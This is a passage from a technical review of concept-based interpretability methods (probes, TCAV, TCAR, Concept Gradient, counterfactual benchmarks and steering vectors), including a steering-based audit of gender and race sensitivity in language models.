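Most of the comparisons above include a held-out test, which is the minimum. But the test only helps if the new examples differ from the training examples in the right way. The maps for random networks passed tests on new sentences but failed on new names. Similarly, new images of familiar digits can't show whether a probe has learned to detect loops or has learned a list of five digits. Telling these apart requires a symbol the probe has not seen, such as a letter with a loop.

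Made-up labels provide a complementary test. For the digits, the analyst would assign "loop" to five random digits, give all images of the same digit the same label, and repeat the comparison. For the birds, the analyst would assign the label to random species, as in the control for the Concept Gradient. Linear probes need this control too, because the layer has far more coordinates than there are species.

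Probing a network with random weights measures how much of a concept the probe can extract from input information that passes through an untrained network. If a kernel probe detects stripes equally well before and after training, its accuracy is not evidence that training produced a nonlinear encoding.

It also helps to compare the probe's accuracy with the model's. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) read answers from the intermediate layers of Gemma-2-2B in two ways. One applied the model's output projection directly, and the other first passed the representation through a small trained neural network. On geography prompts such as "Paris is the capital of", the direct method found the right word for 28% of prompts at its best layer, while the trained network reached 100%. But the model completed only 60% of these prompts correctly. The trained network may have learned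 some of the facts itself, or the model may have represented the answer but output another word.

Billa interprets the difference between the two methods as evidence of nonlinear encoding. However, a trained linear probe scored above 93% in every layer, including layers where the output projection found nothing. The probe's task was probably easier, because the other methods had to pick one word from about 256,000 tokens. Still, the result suggests that some of the information lies along directions that the output projection does not use, which is different from being encoded nonlinearly.

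Another approach is to give the probe only as much power as the rest of the network has. In *Cause and Effect*, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021) detect the concept with a retrained copy of the layers after the cut, much as the Concept Gradient method does. They argue that if this copy can't detect the concept, the original layers can't have used it either.

The argument works only in that direction, and only if the copy had enough training examples. A copy with retrained weights can detect things that the original layers do not use. What the copy can learn also depends on where the analyst cuts the network. At the pixels, the copy is the whole network and can learn almost any visual concept. At the last hidden layer, only a linear map remains before the class scores become probabilities, so the matched probe is linear. Crabbé and van der Schaar found the largest advantage for kernel classifiers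 at this layer, but no single logit can compute what those classifiers add over a linear probe.

### A test for one model and one concept

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a layer of an animal classifier encodes stripes nonlinearly. Four checks, applied to several striped and several plain species, would give a fairly clear answer:

1. Train carefully tuned linear and kernel probes, and compare them on new images of the same species. If they do equally well, the layer gives no reason to prefer the kernel.
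2. If the kernel probe does better, repeat the comparison with "striped" assigned to random species, and again in an untrained network. Its lead should be clearly larger for real stripes in the trained network.
3. Run the images through the network's own later layers without changing any weights. In one of those layers, train a linear probe on some of the species and test it on the others. If it succeeds, the network itself has brought the scattered striped animals to one side of a boundary.
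4. In the earlier layer, find the few directions that the kernel probe relies on, and exchange only that part of the representation between animals. A part taken from any striped species should make the later probe answer "striped", and a part from any plain species should make it answer "plain".

The third check matters most because it uses the network's own computation. In the four-point example, a linear probe trained on tigers at (1, 1) and lions at (1, −1) learns the direction (0, 1). It classifies the zebras at (−1, −1) as plain and the cows at (−1, 1) as striped. A Gaussian-kernel classifier makes the same two mistakes, because the zebras are closer to the lions and the cows are closer to the tigers. Within this layer, only the analyst's labels connect the two striped clusters. If a later layer or the output treats the two clusters alike, as l(h) = h₁h₂ does, the network's computation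 also groups them.

If all four checks succeed, the earlier layer represents stripes nonlinearly and the network itself decodes that representation. If the kernel probe does better in the first comparison but stripe detection does not transfer to new species in any later layer, the probe has probably learned which species' clusters have stripes. None of the studies above carries out all four checks on the same model and concept.

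## Whether the scores measure dependence or presence

If a network scatters striped animals over several clusters, the analyst must still choose among scores that disagree. In the four-point example, the analyst can check a score against the output l(h) = h₁h₂. In a trained network nobody knows the true sensitivity, so researchers compare the scores with something they can observe. Two prominent comparisons use human labels, which record whether a concept is present in an image rather than whether the network's output depends on it.

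### Comparing TCAR and TCAV with human labels

Crabbé and van der Schaar computed both scores for every class-concept pair, using the last hidden layer of their digit, heartbeat and bird networks. They then correlated each score with the true share of examples in the class that show the concept.

| Data | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.00 | .60 |
| Heartbeats | .99 | .74 |
| Birds | .86 | .52 |

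Crabbé and van der Schaar chose concepts that clearly go with certain classes, such as loops with certain digits. They consider it reasonable to expect a network that recognises those classes to rely on these concepts, so a good score should be high where the concept is common. TCAV instead linked American crows with yellow wings and missed the curvature of the digit 2. They conclude that the networks learned the concepts as intended and that TCAV gives the opposite impression.

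However, TCAR is almost certain to do well on this test. Suppose that a share p of a class shows the concept, and that the concept classifier says "present" for a share t of the examples that show it and a share u of those that don't. Then

TCAR = pt + (1 − p)u = u + (t − u)p.

This is a linear function of p. If t and u are the same for every class and t is larger than u, the correlation is exactly 1, even for a mediocre classifier with t = 0.7 and u = 0.3. TCAR leaves out the output map l, so its column would stay the same even if the output weights were random.

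TCAV doesn't try to estimate p, and a correct sensitivity can correlate poorly with it. Crabbé and van der Schaar differentiate the class probability P_k. If an image leaves the network undecided between only two classes, k and j, with logits α_k·h + β_k and α_j·h + β_j, the sensitivity is

S = P_k(1 − P_k)(α_k − α_j)·v.

The sign of S depends on whether the concept favours k over its rival. If the network assigns similar probabilities to "tiger" and "zebra", stripes do little to distinguish them, so S is close to zero and can have either sign, even though every tiger has stripes.

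TCAV may still have been wrong about the crows. Its linear probes were less accurate than the kernel classifiers on these networks, so some of its vectors were probably poor. The correlation can't distinguish a score that is wrong because of a poor vector from one that correctly measures something else. Bai and colleagues make a related objection to TCAR, that a score which ignores how the concept function interacts with the output may explain spurious correlations.

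### Retrieving a bird's attributes

Bai and colleagues tested the Concept Gradient (CG) on the same collection of bird photographs. For single images and for whole species, they ranked 112 attributes by CG score and measured recall, the share of a bird's labelled attributes that appeared in the top 30.

| Network | CG, image | Linear vector, image | CG, species | TCAV, species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
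| Inception-v3 | .61 | .56 | .79 | .62 |
| ResNet-50 | .63 | .56 | .83 | .59 |
| VGG16 | .64 | .53 | .87 | .63 |

A random ranking would have an average recall of 30/112, or .27.

These figures come from the version published in 2023. The 2022 preprint, *Concept Gradient*, reported a much larger advantage, with a recall of .98 on all three networks against .73, .61 and .72 for TCAV. It also reported .31 when the method scored all concepts jointly and .98 when it scored them separately. In the published version, joint scoring gets .35 for images and .41 for species, against .61 and .78 for separate scoring. The methods rank the same in both versions, but the later figures are the ones to cite for the size of the advantage.

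The published definition of recall mistakenly divides the number of correct attributes by k, the length of the list. For species on Inception-v3, CG's recall is .790 with k = 30 and .944 with k = 50. Under that definition, the lists would contain 23.7 and 47.2 correct attributes on average, but 20 extra places can't add 23.5 correct attributes. Bai and colleagues presumably divided by the number of labelled attributes, as is usual.

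They call the labels the ground truth for concept importance, but the labels only record which attributes a species has. Every image of a species also gets the same labels, so a concept function can predict an attribute just by recognising the species. For example, let A be the set of species with yellow wings. Suppose that the concept function becomes the sum of the class scores of the species in A, and that the class scores have perpendicular gradients of equal length. Then for species k,

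CG = 1/|A| if k is in A, and 0 otherwise,

where |A| is the number of species in A. CG would rank all of a species' attributes above all the others. It would do so equally well if A were a random set of species, and even if the network never used wing colour. Real networks don't satisfy these assumptions exactly, but the calculation shows how a high recall could arise without any dependence on the attributes themselves.

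A medical case study in the same paper has a similar weakness. Using a database of 1,700 heart-attack patients, Bai and colleagues trained a network to predict which patients died. They scored complications and compared the scores with the medical literature. For chronic heart failure, which carries a high risk of death, CG gave 3.27 and the linear vector gave −1.26. For rupture of the heart muscle, which is usually fatal, CG gave only 1.62, while the linear vector gave 6.52, its highest score among the six complications the paper discusses. In any case, the literature describes what kills patients, and a network trained on so few of them could have learned something else.

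### Tests with a known answer

A test of dependence needs cases in which the concept is equally present but the output depends on it to different degrees. Some experiments on linear vectors include such cases. Kim and colleagues varied how reliable the captions on photographs were, and Pfau and colleagues turned contrast into a cue for cancer. The sine experiment in *Concept Gradient* also has known derivatives, although its concepts never change direction.

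A test that takes less computation would keep g fixed and train two output maps on the same representations, one with labels that depend on the stripes and the other with labels unrelated to them. A measure of dependence should give the two maps different scores. The analyst would also have to add or remove stripes in some photographs to confirm that only the first map's output changes.

Another option is to build the concepts into the network. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) studies networks with a separate slot for each concept. The method fills the slots with values from two sets of matching inputs and measures how the output changes when a group of slots switches from one set to the other. In a faithful model, slots for inactive concepts should account for almost none of the effect. Most networks have no such slots, but one that does could provide reference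 values for testing other scores.

For an ordinary network, the experimenter has to change the input. Goyal and colleagues proposed the causal concept effect for this purpose in 2019. For a concept C that changes from c to c′, it is

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)].

The notation do(C = c) means that the experimenter sets the concept's value, rather than selecting inputs that already have it. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) illustrates the difference with data in which cats tend to appear with a certain colour. The vectors for "cat" and the colour may then be entangled, so TCAV can report that "cat" influences an output that uses only the colour. Changing the animal while keeping the colour would reveal the error.

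Texts are easier to change in this way than photographs. *CausaLM* (2020) switched the gender of the person a text mentions, kept everything else the same, and averaged the change in the output. For *CEBaB* (2022), people rewrote restaurant reviews to change one aspect, such as the food. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) found that many popular methods estimated these effects badly and often did no better than a naive method that compares matched reviews.

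The concept vectors in *CEBaB* were built using reviews that mention an aspect, favourably or not, as positives and reviews that leave it out as negatives. The vector for food therefore points towards "mentions the food". An edit that turns bad food into good food leaves the review on the same side of the probe, so this vector is poorly suited to predicting the edit's effect on the network's output.

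Toker and colleagues replaced the human editors with a language model and an explicit causal model. The causal model specifies how concepts such as race and experience influence each other, and the language model writes a text, such as a CV, from the values of those concepts. To create a counterfactual, they change one concept, update every concept that depends on it, and have the language model write the text again, keeping all random choices fixed. The reference effect for a text x is f(x̃) − f(x), where x̃ is the rewritten text.

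They judge a method partly by whether it ranks pairs of changes in the same order as the reference effects. This test works for scores with arbitrary units, so it would suit TCAV, the Concept Gradient and the density gradient equally well. Across three datasets and five models, matching methods did best overall but still left much room for improvement. These methods look for a similar text with the other concept value and compare the model's outputs for the two texts. The comparison included attribution methods, the family in which Toker and colleagues place TCAV. No published benchmark of this kind appears to include the concept density or the Concept Gradient.

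The benchmark also contains a clear case of concepts that are present but hardly used. GPT-4o's predictions barely changed when the researchers altered demographic concepts in the texts, although models fine-tuned on the data followed the effects in the causal model. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's later training made it less sensitive to these concepts.

Even with a perfect counterfactual, the analyst must decide whether to count a concept's indirect effects. Suppose that more education leads to better jobs, and that a network uses only the list of jobs on a CV. Changing a candidate's education in the causal model also changes the jobs, so the output changes even though the network doesn't use education directly. The reference effect includes this indirect influence. An analyst who wants to exclude it has to hold the jobs fixed, as joint scoring is meant to do.

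### The best probe and the best steering direction

Steering also changes a concept and observes the output, but it makes the change inside the network. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker asked whether the direction that detects a concept best also changes the output most. They compared a family of directions,

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Δμ is the mean difference and Σ_W is the covariance of the representations within each class. When λ is small, w_λ is a discriminant, a direction adjusted for correlated noise so that it separates the classes well. As λ grows, w_λ approaches the mean difference. In the earlier example of stripes and brightness, with Δμ = (1, 0), correlation 0.5 and variance 1, w_λ is proportional to (1 + λ, −½). It is 27 degrees away from the mean difference at λ = 0, 14 degrees at λ = 1 and 3 degrees at λ = 10.

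Sadeghi and Becker studied truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. They adjusted the strength of each direction so that all disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. They expressed λ in multiples of τ, the average variance per coordinate within a class. Probes worked best near λ = τ, where a text with the concept scored higher than a text without it in 96% to 98% of pairs, compared with 60% to 89% for the mean difference. Steering worked best between λ = 10τ and λ = 316τ.

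For truthfulness, pushing along w_τ had 21% to 64% of the effect of pushing along the mean difference. Repeating the comparison at ten depths in each model gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were.

For sentiment, an intermediate direction had an effect 27% to 56% stronger than the mean difference did, but this gain disappeared in two of the three models when the probe and the steering used the same texts. A stronger effect doesn't make a direction a better representation of the concept, because a small step of fixed length changes the output most when it follows the output's gradient ∇l, whatever the concept is.

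The result applies to choosing a direction for one concept. Across different concepts, those that are easier to detect also tend to be easier to steer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) covers 36 datasets and reports that steering worked better for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were well separated along the mean-difference direction.

It is tempting to extend these findings to the nonlinear methods. The density gradient with a wide kernel is the mean difference, while the gradient of a trained classifier, as used in the Concept Gradient, is closer to a discriminant. This would favour the density gradient as a measure of dependence. In one simple case the connection is exact. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ_W and there are unlimited data, the log ratio of the smoothed densities has the gradient

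(Σ_W + I/(2γ²))⁻¹ Δμ.

This is Sadeghi and Becker's family with λ = 1/(2γ²), so narrowing the kernel moves the vector from the mean difference towards the discriminant. With scikit-learn's default bandwidth and 4,096 coordinates, λ is roughly 2,000τ, and the vector is practically the mean difference. Reaching 100τ would require a kernel so narrow that its typical value is about 10⁻¹⁸, far too small for a few hundred examples to give a reliable estimate.

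In this case the vector is the same at every h, so a nonlinear method has no advantage. When a concept has several clusters, the local vector varies with h, and nobody has shown that the gap between probing and steering persists for such concepts. Sadeghi and Becker studied only single directions and warn that their conclusions may not apply to nonlinear probes.

Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026) have at least tested the density gradient as a steering vector. In *Kernelized Activation Steering*, they move a representation one fixed-length step along ∇ρ, with desired examples as positives and undesired ones as negatives. When they steered image generators towards a style, their method induced it more strongly than a linear method at most of the strengths they tried, and the images still matched their prompts. In language models, it had the strongest effect on all four behaviours that responded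 to steering at all.

These results support ∇ρ more strongly as a way to produce a concept than as a measure of sensitivity. The pull back towards the centre of a cluster helps steering because it keeps the representation among familiar examples, but it also reverses the sign of the sensitivity. Abdullaev and colleagues also take their kernel's bandwidth from the median distance between examples. This makes the kernel wide in a layer with thousands of coordinates, so ∇ρ may often have been close to the mean difference.

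### Auditing a language model with finite steps

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, use steering to check whether a language model's decisions depend on gender or race. They remove any explicit mention of the attribute from the prompt and compute a vector v for it from other texts. Then they replace each representation h with

h′ = h − ((h − h₀)·v̂) v̂ + λv,

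where v̂ is v scaled to length one and h₀ is the average representation of neutral texts. The middle term removes whatever signal the prompt already carries, and the last term adds a chosen amount. For gender, λ runs from −1 at the masculine end to 1 at the feminine end, in steps of 0.2. They define sensitivity as TCAV's derivative but estimate it as the slope of a straight line through the outputs at these strengths. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of slope to measure how well a steering vector works.

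In one task, the models classified 1,000 loan applicants. The table shows the effect of gender on the probability of a "bad credit" verdict, in percentage points. Negative values mean the model was less likely to give this verdict to women than to men.

| Model | Steering | Gender stated in the prompt | Strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.1 | −0.7 | −4.3 |
| Ministral-8B | −2.4 | −1.2 | −2.9 |
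| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.2 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | −3.7 | 1.1 | −1.8 |

An ordinary audit, which writes "female" or "male" into the prompt, would have shown little effect of gender in Llama. The last column is an independent check in which Cyberey and colleagues gave the applicants first names used almost only by women or by men. The results had the same sign as the steering results for all four models and were fairly similar in size for three. The sizes are only roughly comparable, because the steering figure is a slope per unit of λ and the two ends of the scale are two units apart.

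They also checked whether steering disturbed how the models used other information, such as credit history, by computing the share of the output's variance that each variable explains. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, while adding names changed them by up to 0.07. In a nearly linear model, adding a fixed vector would leave the shares unchanged whatever the vector represents, so the check is informative mainly because the method also removes part of each representation.

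A simulated trial shows how much the measured effect of a concept, in this case race, depends on how the concept is changed. For Saul-7B, a legal model, steering towards "black" with a vector derived from dialects raised the conviction rate by 19.7 points, while a vector from another dataset, applied in a different layer, raised it by 4.6. Writing the defendant's statement in African American dialect raised the rate by 2.9 points, but calling the defendant black in the prompt lowered it by 14.7. The model may have no single true sensitivity to race. An auditor has to decide which change matters in practice and test that one.

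### When a derivative and a finite change disagree

A derivative can be tiny even when the output depends heavily on a concept. Suppose a network assigns "zebra" a logit of 6 against all other classes, which gives a probability of 0.998, and removing the stripes would lower the logit by 8. The slope of the probability at that logit is 0.0025, so extrapolating from the derivative gives a drop of 0.02. The probability would actually drop by 0.88, to 0.12. Bai and colleagues therefore recommend interventions for larger changes.

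A linear prediction of steering effects is sometimes good enough. Sadeghi and Becker predicted each direction's effect from its angle to the mean difference and its usable strength, and their predictions had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 with the measured effects. The predictions were less accurate for sentiment, where parts of the push perpendicular to the mean difference also affected the output.

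*Best of both worlds* describes a compromise called integrated conceptual sensitivity, which adds up the derivative along a path to a baseline. If the linear probe has normal v and constant b, one possible baseline is

h′ = h − (h·v + b) v/‖v‖²,

the nearest point on the probe's boundary. The total is then l(h) − l(h′), the full change in the output when the concept's component disappears. The paper warns that a baseline of this kind may not correspond to any real input. The network's behaviour there may then reveal little about how it handles photographs.

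Finite steps along a fixed direction also fail on the four points. Suppose l(h) = h₁h₂ and h₀ = (0, 0), and the auditing method is applied to the two striped corners. If v is the unit vector along (1, 1), the removal step sends both corners to the origin. Moving λ along v then gives an output of λ²/2, and a straight line fitted from λ = −1 to 1 has slope zero. If v = (1, 0), the corners move to (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the outputs are λ and −λ, whose slopes average to zero. The slopes at h and −h cancel for every other direction too, so the audit would detect no dependence even though the output follows the concept perfectly.

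Editing the photographs gives the right answer without any choice of direction. If removing the stripes moves a tiger's representation from (1, 1) to (1, −1) and a zebra's from (−1, −1) to (−1, 1), the output falls by 2 both times. In practice, it is difficult to remove the stripes without changing anything else in the photograph.
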